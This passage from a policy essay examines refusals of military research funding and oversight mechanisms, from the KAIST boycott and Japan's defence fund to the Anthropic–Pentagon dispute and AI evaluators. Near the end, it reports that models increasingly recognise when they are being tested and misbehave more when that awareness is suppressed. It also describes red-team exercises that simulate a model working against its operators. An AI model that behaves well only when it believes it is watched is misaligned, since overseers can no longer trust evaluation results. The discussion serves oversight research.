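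Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST in early March what the centre was doing. After about two weeks without an answer, he proposed a boycott, according to Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research projects until the president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lucy Suchman, who later co-wrote the study of the Pentagon's funding calls.

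The signatories refused to work with KAIST because it had partnered with an arms company, but they were not turning down military money themselves. They gave up very little, while KAIST could have lost a great deal. A university that wants to rank with the best in the world can replace one foreign partner fairly easily, but not most of the famous researchers in a field at once.

KAIST replied within days. Its statement, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, ruled out research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh said at first that this left "some questions unanswered", because he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects. But the organisers, who had planned to release the letter on 4 April, had called off the boycott by 9 April, according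 to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

Nobody outside KAIST seems to have checked its assurance. Neither the news report nor the organisers' notice mentions an inspection, a list of projects or a date for a follow-up. The wording was also hard to test. An unmanned submarine that finds a ship and waits for an officer to press a button is arguably under meaningful human control, even if the officer has only four seconds to decide. KAIST had given the signatories the promise they asked for, but it did not rule out most of what the newspapers had described.

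People then overstated the promise as they retold it. KAIST had ruled out autonomous weapons that lacked human control, but the organisers wrote in their notice that KAIST "would not develop autonomous weapons", and Discover reported in its headline that the boycott had terminated a project. KAIST said that it had never intended to build such weapons. If that is true, the boycott stopped nothing; otherwise, it may have changed the centre's plans, or only its publicity. The centre continued, and Walsh did not object, since he thought AI had legitimate military uses such as clearing minefields.

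The boycott did show that researchers can get an answer from a university within days after a month of private questions has failed. The signatories could have used the same pressure to ask for more, such as a public list of the centre's projects, updated yearly, or a seat for an outside researcher on whatever committee approved them. KAIST might have refused, because Hanwha had commercial secrets to protect, but the signatories would have learned something from a refusal too.

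### Moving the laboratory off campus

After protests in 1969 against the Vietnam War, two American universities gave up laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles. MIT renamed the laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, in 1970 and made it an independent non-profit company in 1973. In 1970, Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), whose contracts included studies of counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia.

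Military work continued at both laboratories after their universities spun them off. Draper, whose offices are still a short walk from MIT, designed the guidance for the Navy's Trident missiles. SRI kept its Pentagon clients, and a DARPA project it led in the 2000s produced the technology behind Apple's Siri. The engineers, equipment and contracts moved with the laboratories, so the military lost nothing it needed. Spinning off a laboratory therefore withholds less from the military than turning down a grant, which at least keeps the professor's own skills out of the project.

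Many of the Stanford protesters had instead wanted the university to take closer control of SRI and end its war research, which they expected an independent SRI to continue. At MIT, a review panel had recommended keeping the laboratories and giving them a better balance of military and civilian work. Either plan might have failed, since the Pentagon could have taken its contracts to a company, but neither university could try either plan once the laboratories were independent. On the four tests, separation made the universities more independent of the Pentagon but took the laboratories out of the universities' coverage.

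Separation still had some value for the professors and students who stayed, because they no longer belonged to an institution that designed missile guidance and less secret work was done on the campus where open research took place. Klare (2023), in *The Pentagon’s Quest for Academic Intelligence*, describes this separation as the general pattern after the Vietnam War, when universities moved classified research into restricted centres away from students. MIT itself kept the Lincoln Laboratory, a large military research centre in a suburb of Boston.

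The separation didn't last in AI. In 2019, fifty years after the protests, the Air Force put $15 million into an AI Accelerator on MIT's main campus, where airmen work alongside professors and students. Klare objects to the presence of serving personnel. But for oversight, a project on campus has advantages over one at Draper, because the university's rules apply to it and students can at least approach the people working on it.

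### Japan's fund and the scientists who stayed away

Japan offers better evidence because its defence ministry counted the applications to its research fund. After the Second World War, Japanese scientists vowed to avoid military research, in repentance for having helped the armed forces (The Japan Times, 2017). The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, made the vow formal in 1950 and repeated it in 1967. The ministry opened the fund in fiscal 2015 for basic research with both civilian and military uses.

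The council responded in March 2017 with a non-binding statement. The council called the fund problematic because its clear aim was to develop defence equipment, and asked universities to set up their own technical and ethical reviews of research that might count as military. According to The Japan News' *Applications from Universities Triple for Defense Research Subsidy Program* (2025), the statement is why universities submitted only about ten applications a year from fiscal 2018.

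The ministry's figures, in 防衛省's *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, an official summary of the fund, make the story less simple.

| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | Public institute applications | Company applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 22 | 29 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 27 | 55 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 12 | 49 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 40 | 71 |
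| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 36 | 55 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 55 | 104 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 83 | 134 |

University applications fell most steeply in 2016, before the statement. Applications from companies and public institutes fell about as steeply that year, so aversion to military work probably wasn't the main cause. The low acceptance rate may have discouraged applicants, since the fund had accepted only nine of the 109 proposals in its first round.

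In 2017 the ministry multiplied the fund's budget by 18. Companies sent in more than five times as many applications as the year before, but universities sent in one fewer. By 2020 universities accounted for 9 of 120 applications. The council's statement is the obvious explanation for their reluctance, but the fund had been publicly debated since it opened, and some universities might have stayed away without the statement.

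The ministry funded other applicants instead. In 2017 it chose 14 projects, nine from companies, five from public institutes and none from universities, though some university researchers may have joined as partners. The companies probably did different research than the universities would have, since a mathematics professor and a radar manufacturer tend to propose different projects. But the ministry still spent roughly ¥10 billion a year through the fund while universities avoided it, so their refusal did not reduce the amount of research it bought, even though it changed who did the work and probably which subjects they studied.

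In July 2022 the council said it was "unrealistic" to separate technologies sharply into those with military uses and those without. University applications doubled the next year, and again the year after. Some institutions had said they found it hard to apply because the ministry commissioned the research, so in 2025 the ministry also added a subsidy for projects that researchers direct themselves. Of the 49 projects it chose that year, 29 were funded through the subsidy.

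This is one of the few cases in which refusal seems to have got researchers a better contract. The ministry now promises not to restrict publication or let its officials interfere in the content of the research. Either promise would have improved the terms for a DARPA contractor on ASIMOV. It is hard to say how much the boycott and the ministry's wish to compete for talent each contributed, but a funder with plenty of university applicants would have had less reason to make the offer.

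By 2026 the reluctance had largely gone. *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026), a column in the conservative newspaper 世界日報, reports that universities submitted 291 applications and won about 60 per cent of the awards. *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, a Vietnamese report in An ninh Thủ đô that credits The Japan Times, says the ministry received 560 applications and chose 47. Universities therefore won about 28 awards, roughly one for every ten applications they submitted. A single university's refusal now has almost no effect on the ministry, because hundreds of unsuccessful applicants would like its place.

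The Japanese defence ministry's *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマ案* lists AI first among its 23 draft research themes for fiscal 2026. Universities have kept some checks. Nagoya University, for example, asks anyone who wants to apply to contact its research safety office, ideally three weeks ahead, even if they would only be a partner in someone else's project. A rule like this covers subawards, which American spending records often miss.

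The government wants something more permanent than grants. In July 2026 it adopted a strategy that includes research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, with security measures against leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. 오's *日, 대학·국립연구기관에 방위전문연구소 신설*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the ministry also plans centres at universities and national institutes by fiscal 2031, whose results would in principle be open. If both plans go ahead, Japan will have off-campus bases similar to Draper and university centres similar to the AI Accelerator at about the same time.

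### Germany's civil clauses

Some German universities have written refusal into their rules through a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a voluntary commitment to do research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. Goessner (2025), a critic of military influence in education, dates the first to the University of Bremen in 1986 and says about 70 universities and colleges now have one. Some German states have also put such clauses into their higher education laws.

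A civil clause restricts the purpose of research but has much less effect on how others use the results. Suppose a university with a clause tests how well a detector picks out pedestrians in fog. If a carmaker pays, the project is civilian and the university can publish the results. Any army can then read them, though it has no say over the question or over publication. If the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, pay for the same test, the clause probably rules it out. The clause would also rule out some work that opponents of autonomous weapons might want, such as an independent test of whether a military drone can recognise civilians.

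Bavaria banned civil clauses in a law of 23 July 2024, although by Goessner's account no Bavarian university had one. The law's text, in Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *VerfGH München, Entscheidung v. 03.03.2026* (2026), the judgment of the state's constitutional court, contains four rules for universities:

- They should cooperate with the Bundeswehr.
- They must cooperate if the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, finds that national security requires it.
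- Germany and its NATO allies may also use research results for military purposes.
- Universities may not restrict research to civilian uses.

The teachers' union GEW and about 200 other plaintiffs challenged the law. On 3 March 2026 the court struck down the duty to cooperate on demand and left the other three rules in place. GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) calls the ruling an important partial victory for academic freedom.

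According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's press release, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the court found that forced cooperation violated academic freedom, but only because Bavaria had no power to pass the rule, since defence is a matter for the federal parliament. This limits the victory, because the ruling leaves open whether the federal parliament could pass a similar rule.

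The court held that the plaintiffs had not shown how the ban on civil clauses infringed their rights, so it did not decide whether a state may impose such a ban. The ban might affect a university's right to run its own affairs, but only a body that holds this right, such as a university or faculty, could bring that complaint, and none had joined the case. A Bavarian university could still sue, but this is unlikely to happen soon because it would be suing the state that provides most of its budget over a clause it has so far managed without.

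A Bavarian university cannot announce in advance that it will refuse all Bundeswehr contracts. It can probably still refuse a particular one, because "should" leaves room for exceptions and the ministry can no longer overrule the university under this law.

### Britain's Defence Universities Alliance

Britain is asking universities to promise not to refuse military money, though it has not banned refusal. On 13 July 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard launched the Defence Universities Alliance at the University of Manchester. The government chose its 35 founding members from almost 100 applicants, according to Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026), though University of Oxford's *Oxford joins new Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) counts 34. The ministry had at first wanted up to 20, according to Ministry of Defence's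 *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance* (2026), so universities were clearly willing to join.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026) commits the universities that sign it to "actively growing" their research in fields relevant to defence, letting arms companies and the armed forces attend careers events, meeting a baseline for research security, and upholding the national concordat on research integrity. The charter does not oblige a university to accept any given contract, and there is no penalty for breaking the charter. But a vice-chancellor who has publicly promised growth will find it awkward to explain a refusal, particularly to the ministry's chief scientific adviser, who co-chairs the alliance. The ministry also provides the alliance's secretariat, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance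 FAQs* (2026).

One clause could improve disclosure because it requires members to publish the defence-related research they do. Manchester's web page on defence did not do this. In the same sentence, members are also asked to raise awareness of why supporting defence matters, so what they publish may read more like promotional material than a register. A member could satisfy both critics and the ministry by listing each project's funder, value and publication terms.

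The ministry says in the charter that it is working with UK Research and Innovation so that the agency's grants give "greater support" to defence aims. This may matter more than any of the promises, because a university that refuses military money usually counts on civilian grants to fill the gap. The department in the earlier example, which gets 15 per cent of its budget from the military, has a net loss of 7.5 per cent if it can replace half of that money. If civilian funders also turn towards defence and it can replace only a quarter, the loss rises to 11.25 per cent. The Alan Turing Institute's civilian funder gave it little protection when a minister wanted more defence work.

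At Manchester, students blocked the entrances during what they called the "secret" launch of a defence alliance, and one climbed onto the roof. The Tab's *Students campaign against the University of Manchester joining defence alliance* quoted a unionised staff member who said the alliance threatened academic freedom, made academics complicit in war crimes, and had gone ahead without consulting staff or students. Campaigners added that promoting arms careers violated a long-standing students' union policy. The university answered that it had always helped society respond to the challenges of the time and that the alliance would create opportunities for researchers and students, but the reply printed in The Tab did not mention consultation.

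The complaint about consultation is the easiest to settle. *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, reports that critics want every member to publish the minutes and governance papers behind its decision to join. A university that did consult its staff would lose nothing by publishing them. The charge of complicity in war crimes is much harder to support from the charter, which commits institutions to broad aims and does not assign any academic to a project.

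### Whose academic freedom?

People on both sides of these disputes say they are defending academic freedom, but they mostly have different people in mind. In the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, a speaker for the 2024 law argued that a university with a civil clause denies its own researchers the freedom to work in any direction. The court similarly said that the ban on civil clauses favours individual freedom, because it keeps universities from preventing inventors from putting their results to military use. The column in 世界日報 also welcomed the rise in Japanese applications on these grounds, arguing that each university and researcher should decide and that the Science Council had created an atmosphere in which they couldn't.

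The academic freedom argument is strong against a rule that stops a willing professor from publishing a useful result, but weaker as an argument for military contracts. Academic freedom protects a professor's right to choose her questions and publish the answers, but it has never obliged the university to sign any contract she likes. A contract that lets an official block her paper also restricts her freedom more directly than a civil clause does, because it can stop her from publishing work she has already done.

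Opponents of military funding worry about how a whole university changes when much of its money comes from the military. *Nature* argued in a 2018 editorial, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, that governments paying academics to help develop weapons threaten "independent and curiosity-driven research". No single grant does this, but a young researcher may have few options if the posts, equipment and doctoral students are all in laboratories with defence contracts. Banning military funding would also narrow researchers' options. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, points out in the same article that a good deal of military-funded work is health research, which a blanket ban would also stop.

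The Science Council's experience suggests that informal pressure can restrict people as much as a rule. Japanese engineers were legally free to apply for the defence ministry's money in 2019, but only nine universities' proposals came in. Pressure could also push researchers towards military work. In 2027, British engineers will be legally free to refuse to work with their own defence ministry, even at a university that has promised to grow its defence research. Anyone who thinks the Japanese engineers were under improper pressure should worry about these British engineers too.

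The charter mentions academic freedom once, where it requires members to resist foreign interference with it. It has no matching clause about interference from the ministry, an arms company or the university's own managers. The ministry could add one at no cost, promising that staff and students may decline defence work without harm to their careers. A university with a civil clause could make a similar concession by allowing safety tests for the military, as long as the researchers are free to publish whatever they find.

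## Do these mechanisms reach AI companies and contract evaluators?

Much of the newest military AI comes from companies, which have no students to protest against the work and usually no ethics board. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Like military-funded laboratories, such companies study whether their models are reliable and controllable, but they do so to sell a product and mostly with their own money.

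### When a company needs an ethics board

The Common Rule applies to federally funded research on human subjects, so a software company that ran the reservist trial for the Army would need a review board's approval, just as a university would. The company could set up its own board or hire a commercial one. Commercial boards are legal, but they depend on repeat business from the companies whose research they review.

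If the company paid for the trial itself, the rule would not normally apply, though the Pentagon's own instruction might if the company recruited soldiers. In the best-known example of this gap, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users in January 2012 to test whether seeing gloomier posts would lead them to write gloomier posts. The users had agreed only to the site's terms. Two of the three researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and held the data.

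AI companies routinely give different versions of a model to different customers and compare the results. Even if a federal contract pays for this, a company can argue that the work is not research because it aims to improve a product rather than produce generalizable knowledge. When the Pentagon buys access to a finished model, it is buying a service, so the officers who use the model are customers and the people described in the files they feed into it are not research subjects.

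### What companies have instead

Instead of an ethics board, a company usually has a usage policy that customers must accept, an internal process for choosing customers and projects, and contract terms. Outsiders seldom see the internal process or the contract terms, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made some of them public. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

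Anthropic protects the commercial version of its model, Claude, in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy. The military and intelligence agencies use a separate version, Claude Gov, on which the detection software offers much weaker protection. The software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene.

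Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than its commercial one. It allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the department was doing.

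A usage policy covers what a customer does with the technology afterwards, which ethics boards must leave out of their risk assessments. But a board can send someone to observe a study, whereas Anthropic could not observe how its technology was used. It would have learned of a breach only if someone at the Pentagon or one of its contractors had disclosed it. The company was also not independent of the customer it was supposed to restrain, because that customer was paying it. Its only powers were to refuse to sign a contract or to sue after a breach.

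### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Both restrictions were in force throughout, and the department did not treat them as a security risk.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later warned universities about their foreign ties.

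Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. This is the kind of safety finding that the Pentagon pays researchers for. A developer tested a system and told a customer that it was unfit for a particular job. On surveillance, he also worried about errors, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his main point was that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. That is a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and the Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress should make it.

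The department had a reasonable case on control too. A commander who has bought a tool expects to decide how to use it within the law, and does not want to need the supplier's permission during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

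Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, because the department would be calling Claude too dangerous to use while also claiming to need it.

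On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. In a staff memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but few people outside OpenAI and the Pentagon could check the safeguards themselves.

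The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

The government had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged the exclusion in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to do the same on 8 April. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

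The courts then reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedural mistakes | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
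| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld, two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that a four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale. In it, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press, and the judge ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment. Her ruling protected Anthropic from the punishment but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

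The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority pointed to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Judge Lin had given much less weight to what appear to be the same incidents. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeal ruling, had shown at the May hearing that intent was not his main concern. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson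 dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now both rulings apply, so Hegseth cannot bar the military's suppliers from all dealings with Anthropic, but he can keep its products out of Pentagon contracts. The government only had to win once, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

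The appeal ruling could affect safety research well beyond Anthropic. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude might constrain military operations, even if the company does nothing further to the model, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Much alignment research tries to train models to refuse harmful instructions. If a tendency to refuse can make a model a supply chain risk, a company has a reason not to publish a test showing that its model refuses some lawful orders. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* also warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

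### What the refusal achieved

Signing a new supplier is much quicker than switching to it, so Anthropic was harder to replace than OpenAI's deal makes it look. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September Vincent (2026) reported, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the classified work was still being moved. The final deadline was 30 September, about seven months after the refusal. Judge Lin's injunction may account for some of the delay. Even so, a supplier whose product is already built into classified systems has more bargaining power than one bidding for a first contract.

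There is no public evidence that the Pentagon was about to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, so nobody can say that the refusal prevented a particular harm. Anthropic's limits also allowed many other military uses. Toh and Ayoub note reports that American forces used Claude in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro.

The refusal may have helped to get similar limits into a competitor's contract. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the principles OpenAI published on 8 July for its national security work. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for high-stakes automated decisions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted three limits from OpenAI, though it punished another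 company for insisting on two.

But Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. OpenAI may have won an exception, or its limits may forbid only what law and policy already forbid, which would make them compatible with "any lawful use" but add very little. Readers would need to see the contract's wording to know which is true, especially its definitions of "mass" and "direct".

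One project shows how much depends on the meaning of "direct". In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that turns a commander's orders into missions for drone swarms. Toh and Ayoub report that a successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. OpenAI could say that the commander directs the drones and its model only translates, but a critic could reply that turning "clear that ridge" into coordinates and tasks is a substantial part of directing them. An outside reviewer with access to the contract and the system could settle this, but a usage policy does not provide for one.

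Anthropic risked far more than the Pentagon agreement it lost, which was worth at most $100 million a year. It told the court that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. On the leverage measure, the agreement alone would give the Pentagon a modest hold over a large company. The additional loss would come from other customers, because a funder that can order its contractors to drop a supplier can threaten much more than its own share of the supplier's income.

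Government lawyers told Judge Lin that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude on work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. Hegseth's order had barred contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. A smaller company might have given in before government lawyers narrowed the threat.

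Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeal. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported the company. But OpenAI and Google did not join Anthropic's refusal. This was the main difference from the KAIST boycott, which most of the leading figures in the field joined. If all four companies that won the July 2025 agreements had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers.

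Competitors who privately agreed on terms might violate antitrust law, though, and the companies' limits would still be only as strong as their contracts. Congress could avoid both problems by writing the two limits into law. OpenAI says it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

### Evaluators with two kinds of client

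Clients rely on the judgement of a company that tests AI for them, so they need to know who else is paying it. The case of the British consultancy Faculty shows how difficult this can be to find out. In late 2024, the UK government body that tests advanced models, the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), hired Faculty to survey how people use language models for crime and other undesirable purposes.

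In January 2025 The Guardian reported that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones. The newspaper relied on a statement from Hadean, one of Faculty's defence partners, that Faculty had experience putting AI models onto drones. The two companies' joint work included identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring how swarms might operate. The Guardian understood that this work did not include weapons targeting.

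Faculty replied that it helps its defence partners build safer and more robust systems, has strict ethical policies and follows the Ministry of Defence's guidance on AI. It also pointed to its ten years of experience in AI safety. Because of confidentiality agreements, it would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force.

None of this shows that Faculty's defence work affected its work for the institute. Surveying criminal misuse does not involve assessing anyone's drone software, and a firm that has put models onto real machines may well notice faults that a purely academic tester would miss. The conflict would become serious if the institute asked Faculty to test a model that Faculty was also adapting for a defence client, since a bad result would harm Faculty's own business. A milder risk is that a firm with military customers has some reason to leave out military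 uses when deciding what counts as misuse, and a reader of the finished survey would not notice the omission.

Disclosure could help with both problems without revealing any secret project. An evaluator could state, in each report:

- which of the tested company's models it sells, adapts or builds on;
- roughly what share of its income comes from defence;
- whether any client could change the report or delay it;
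- which staff worked both on the test and on a related product.

The institute could then give the test to another evaluator, which it cannot do if it learns about the conflict from a newspaper. Disclosure helps the public less. Readers who know that an evaluator has arms clients can trust its findings somewhat less, but they cannot repeat its test if only the evaluator was allowed to examine the model.

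American law is stricter about conventional weapons. When the military runs operational tests on a major weapon programme, the contractor's employees generally cannot help conduct them. The Pentagon's test director also cannot hire an adviser who helped develop the system, unless the director finds in writing that the adviser can be impartial. A language model that the Pentagon buys as a service may never count as a major weapon programme, in which case these rules would not cover its evaluators.

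A larger number of evaluators would make each one's conflicts of interest matter less. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for more evaluators because developers have conflicts of interest and two competent testers can find different dangers in the same model. CNAS wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use their purchasing to build a market of independent evaluators. That would make evaluators less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on the Pentagon. An evaluator that depends on defence contracts will find it easier to report that a model disobeys orders than to report a problem with the orders themselves.

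### Testing inside the Pentagon

If neither universities nor companies can supply an independent check, the government must. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own purchases. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has reported on how it performs in realistic conditions. This design is strong by the four tests because the office has access to the system, it can report to Congress, and a bad report can delay full production.

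Hegseth's staff cuts of May 2025 hurt the office's information work most. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its assessment of risks to civilians. These cuts reinforce each other. A tester might establish that a targeting system finds 95 per cent of vehicles, but working out who is likely to be near them takes a different kind of specialist.

The office's main power also fits AI models badly. A tank design reaches full production once, and the law can delay that step until there is a report. But the Pentagon wants its suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release, and there may never be a decision to "produce" a model that thousands of staff already use.

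Some independent testing does take place. Evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the department approves it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Such testing is better than taking a developer's word, and it undermines Michael's fear of hidden biases, because the government never explained why its own tests would miss them.

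Tests of this kind probably miss some problems, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80 per cent of cases in some evaluations, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. A good score may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it thinks someone is checking.

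CNAS recommends building test environments that realistically imitate national security systems. It also proposes exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, with the access to email or code that the real model would have, to see whether the safeguards catch the team. This test is useful even if nobody can tell what the model intends, because it measures the safeguards and not the model.

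### Congress and the inspectors general

Congress has the most authority of any overseer, since it supplies the money and can change the law. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also told the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. These duties are useful, but the agencies will be checking their own purchases.

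Toh and Ayoub write that even basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how well they work, are often hidden from Congress. The Pentagon's AI project inventories are secret, though it reportedly had more than 800 unclassified projects by 2023. The budget is not much clearer. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, which includes the cost of the drones as well as the AI but leaves out AI in other weapons. The Pentagon may lack information too, because companies can treat the data needed to monitor a system's performance as their property.

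The Anthropic case shows how a duty to inform Congress can fail. The first law that Hegseth used requires the secretary to write to several committees, explaining the risk and the basis for the decision. It allows him to exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth sent the letters, but they did not describe what other measures the department had considered, and Judge Lin found nothing about this elsewhere in the record. So the committees could not have judged whether the exclusion was necessary. The supporting memo became public only because a rich company sued, and an evaluator with 20 staff could not have paid for a lawsuit.

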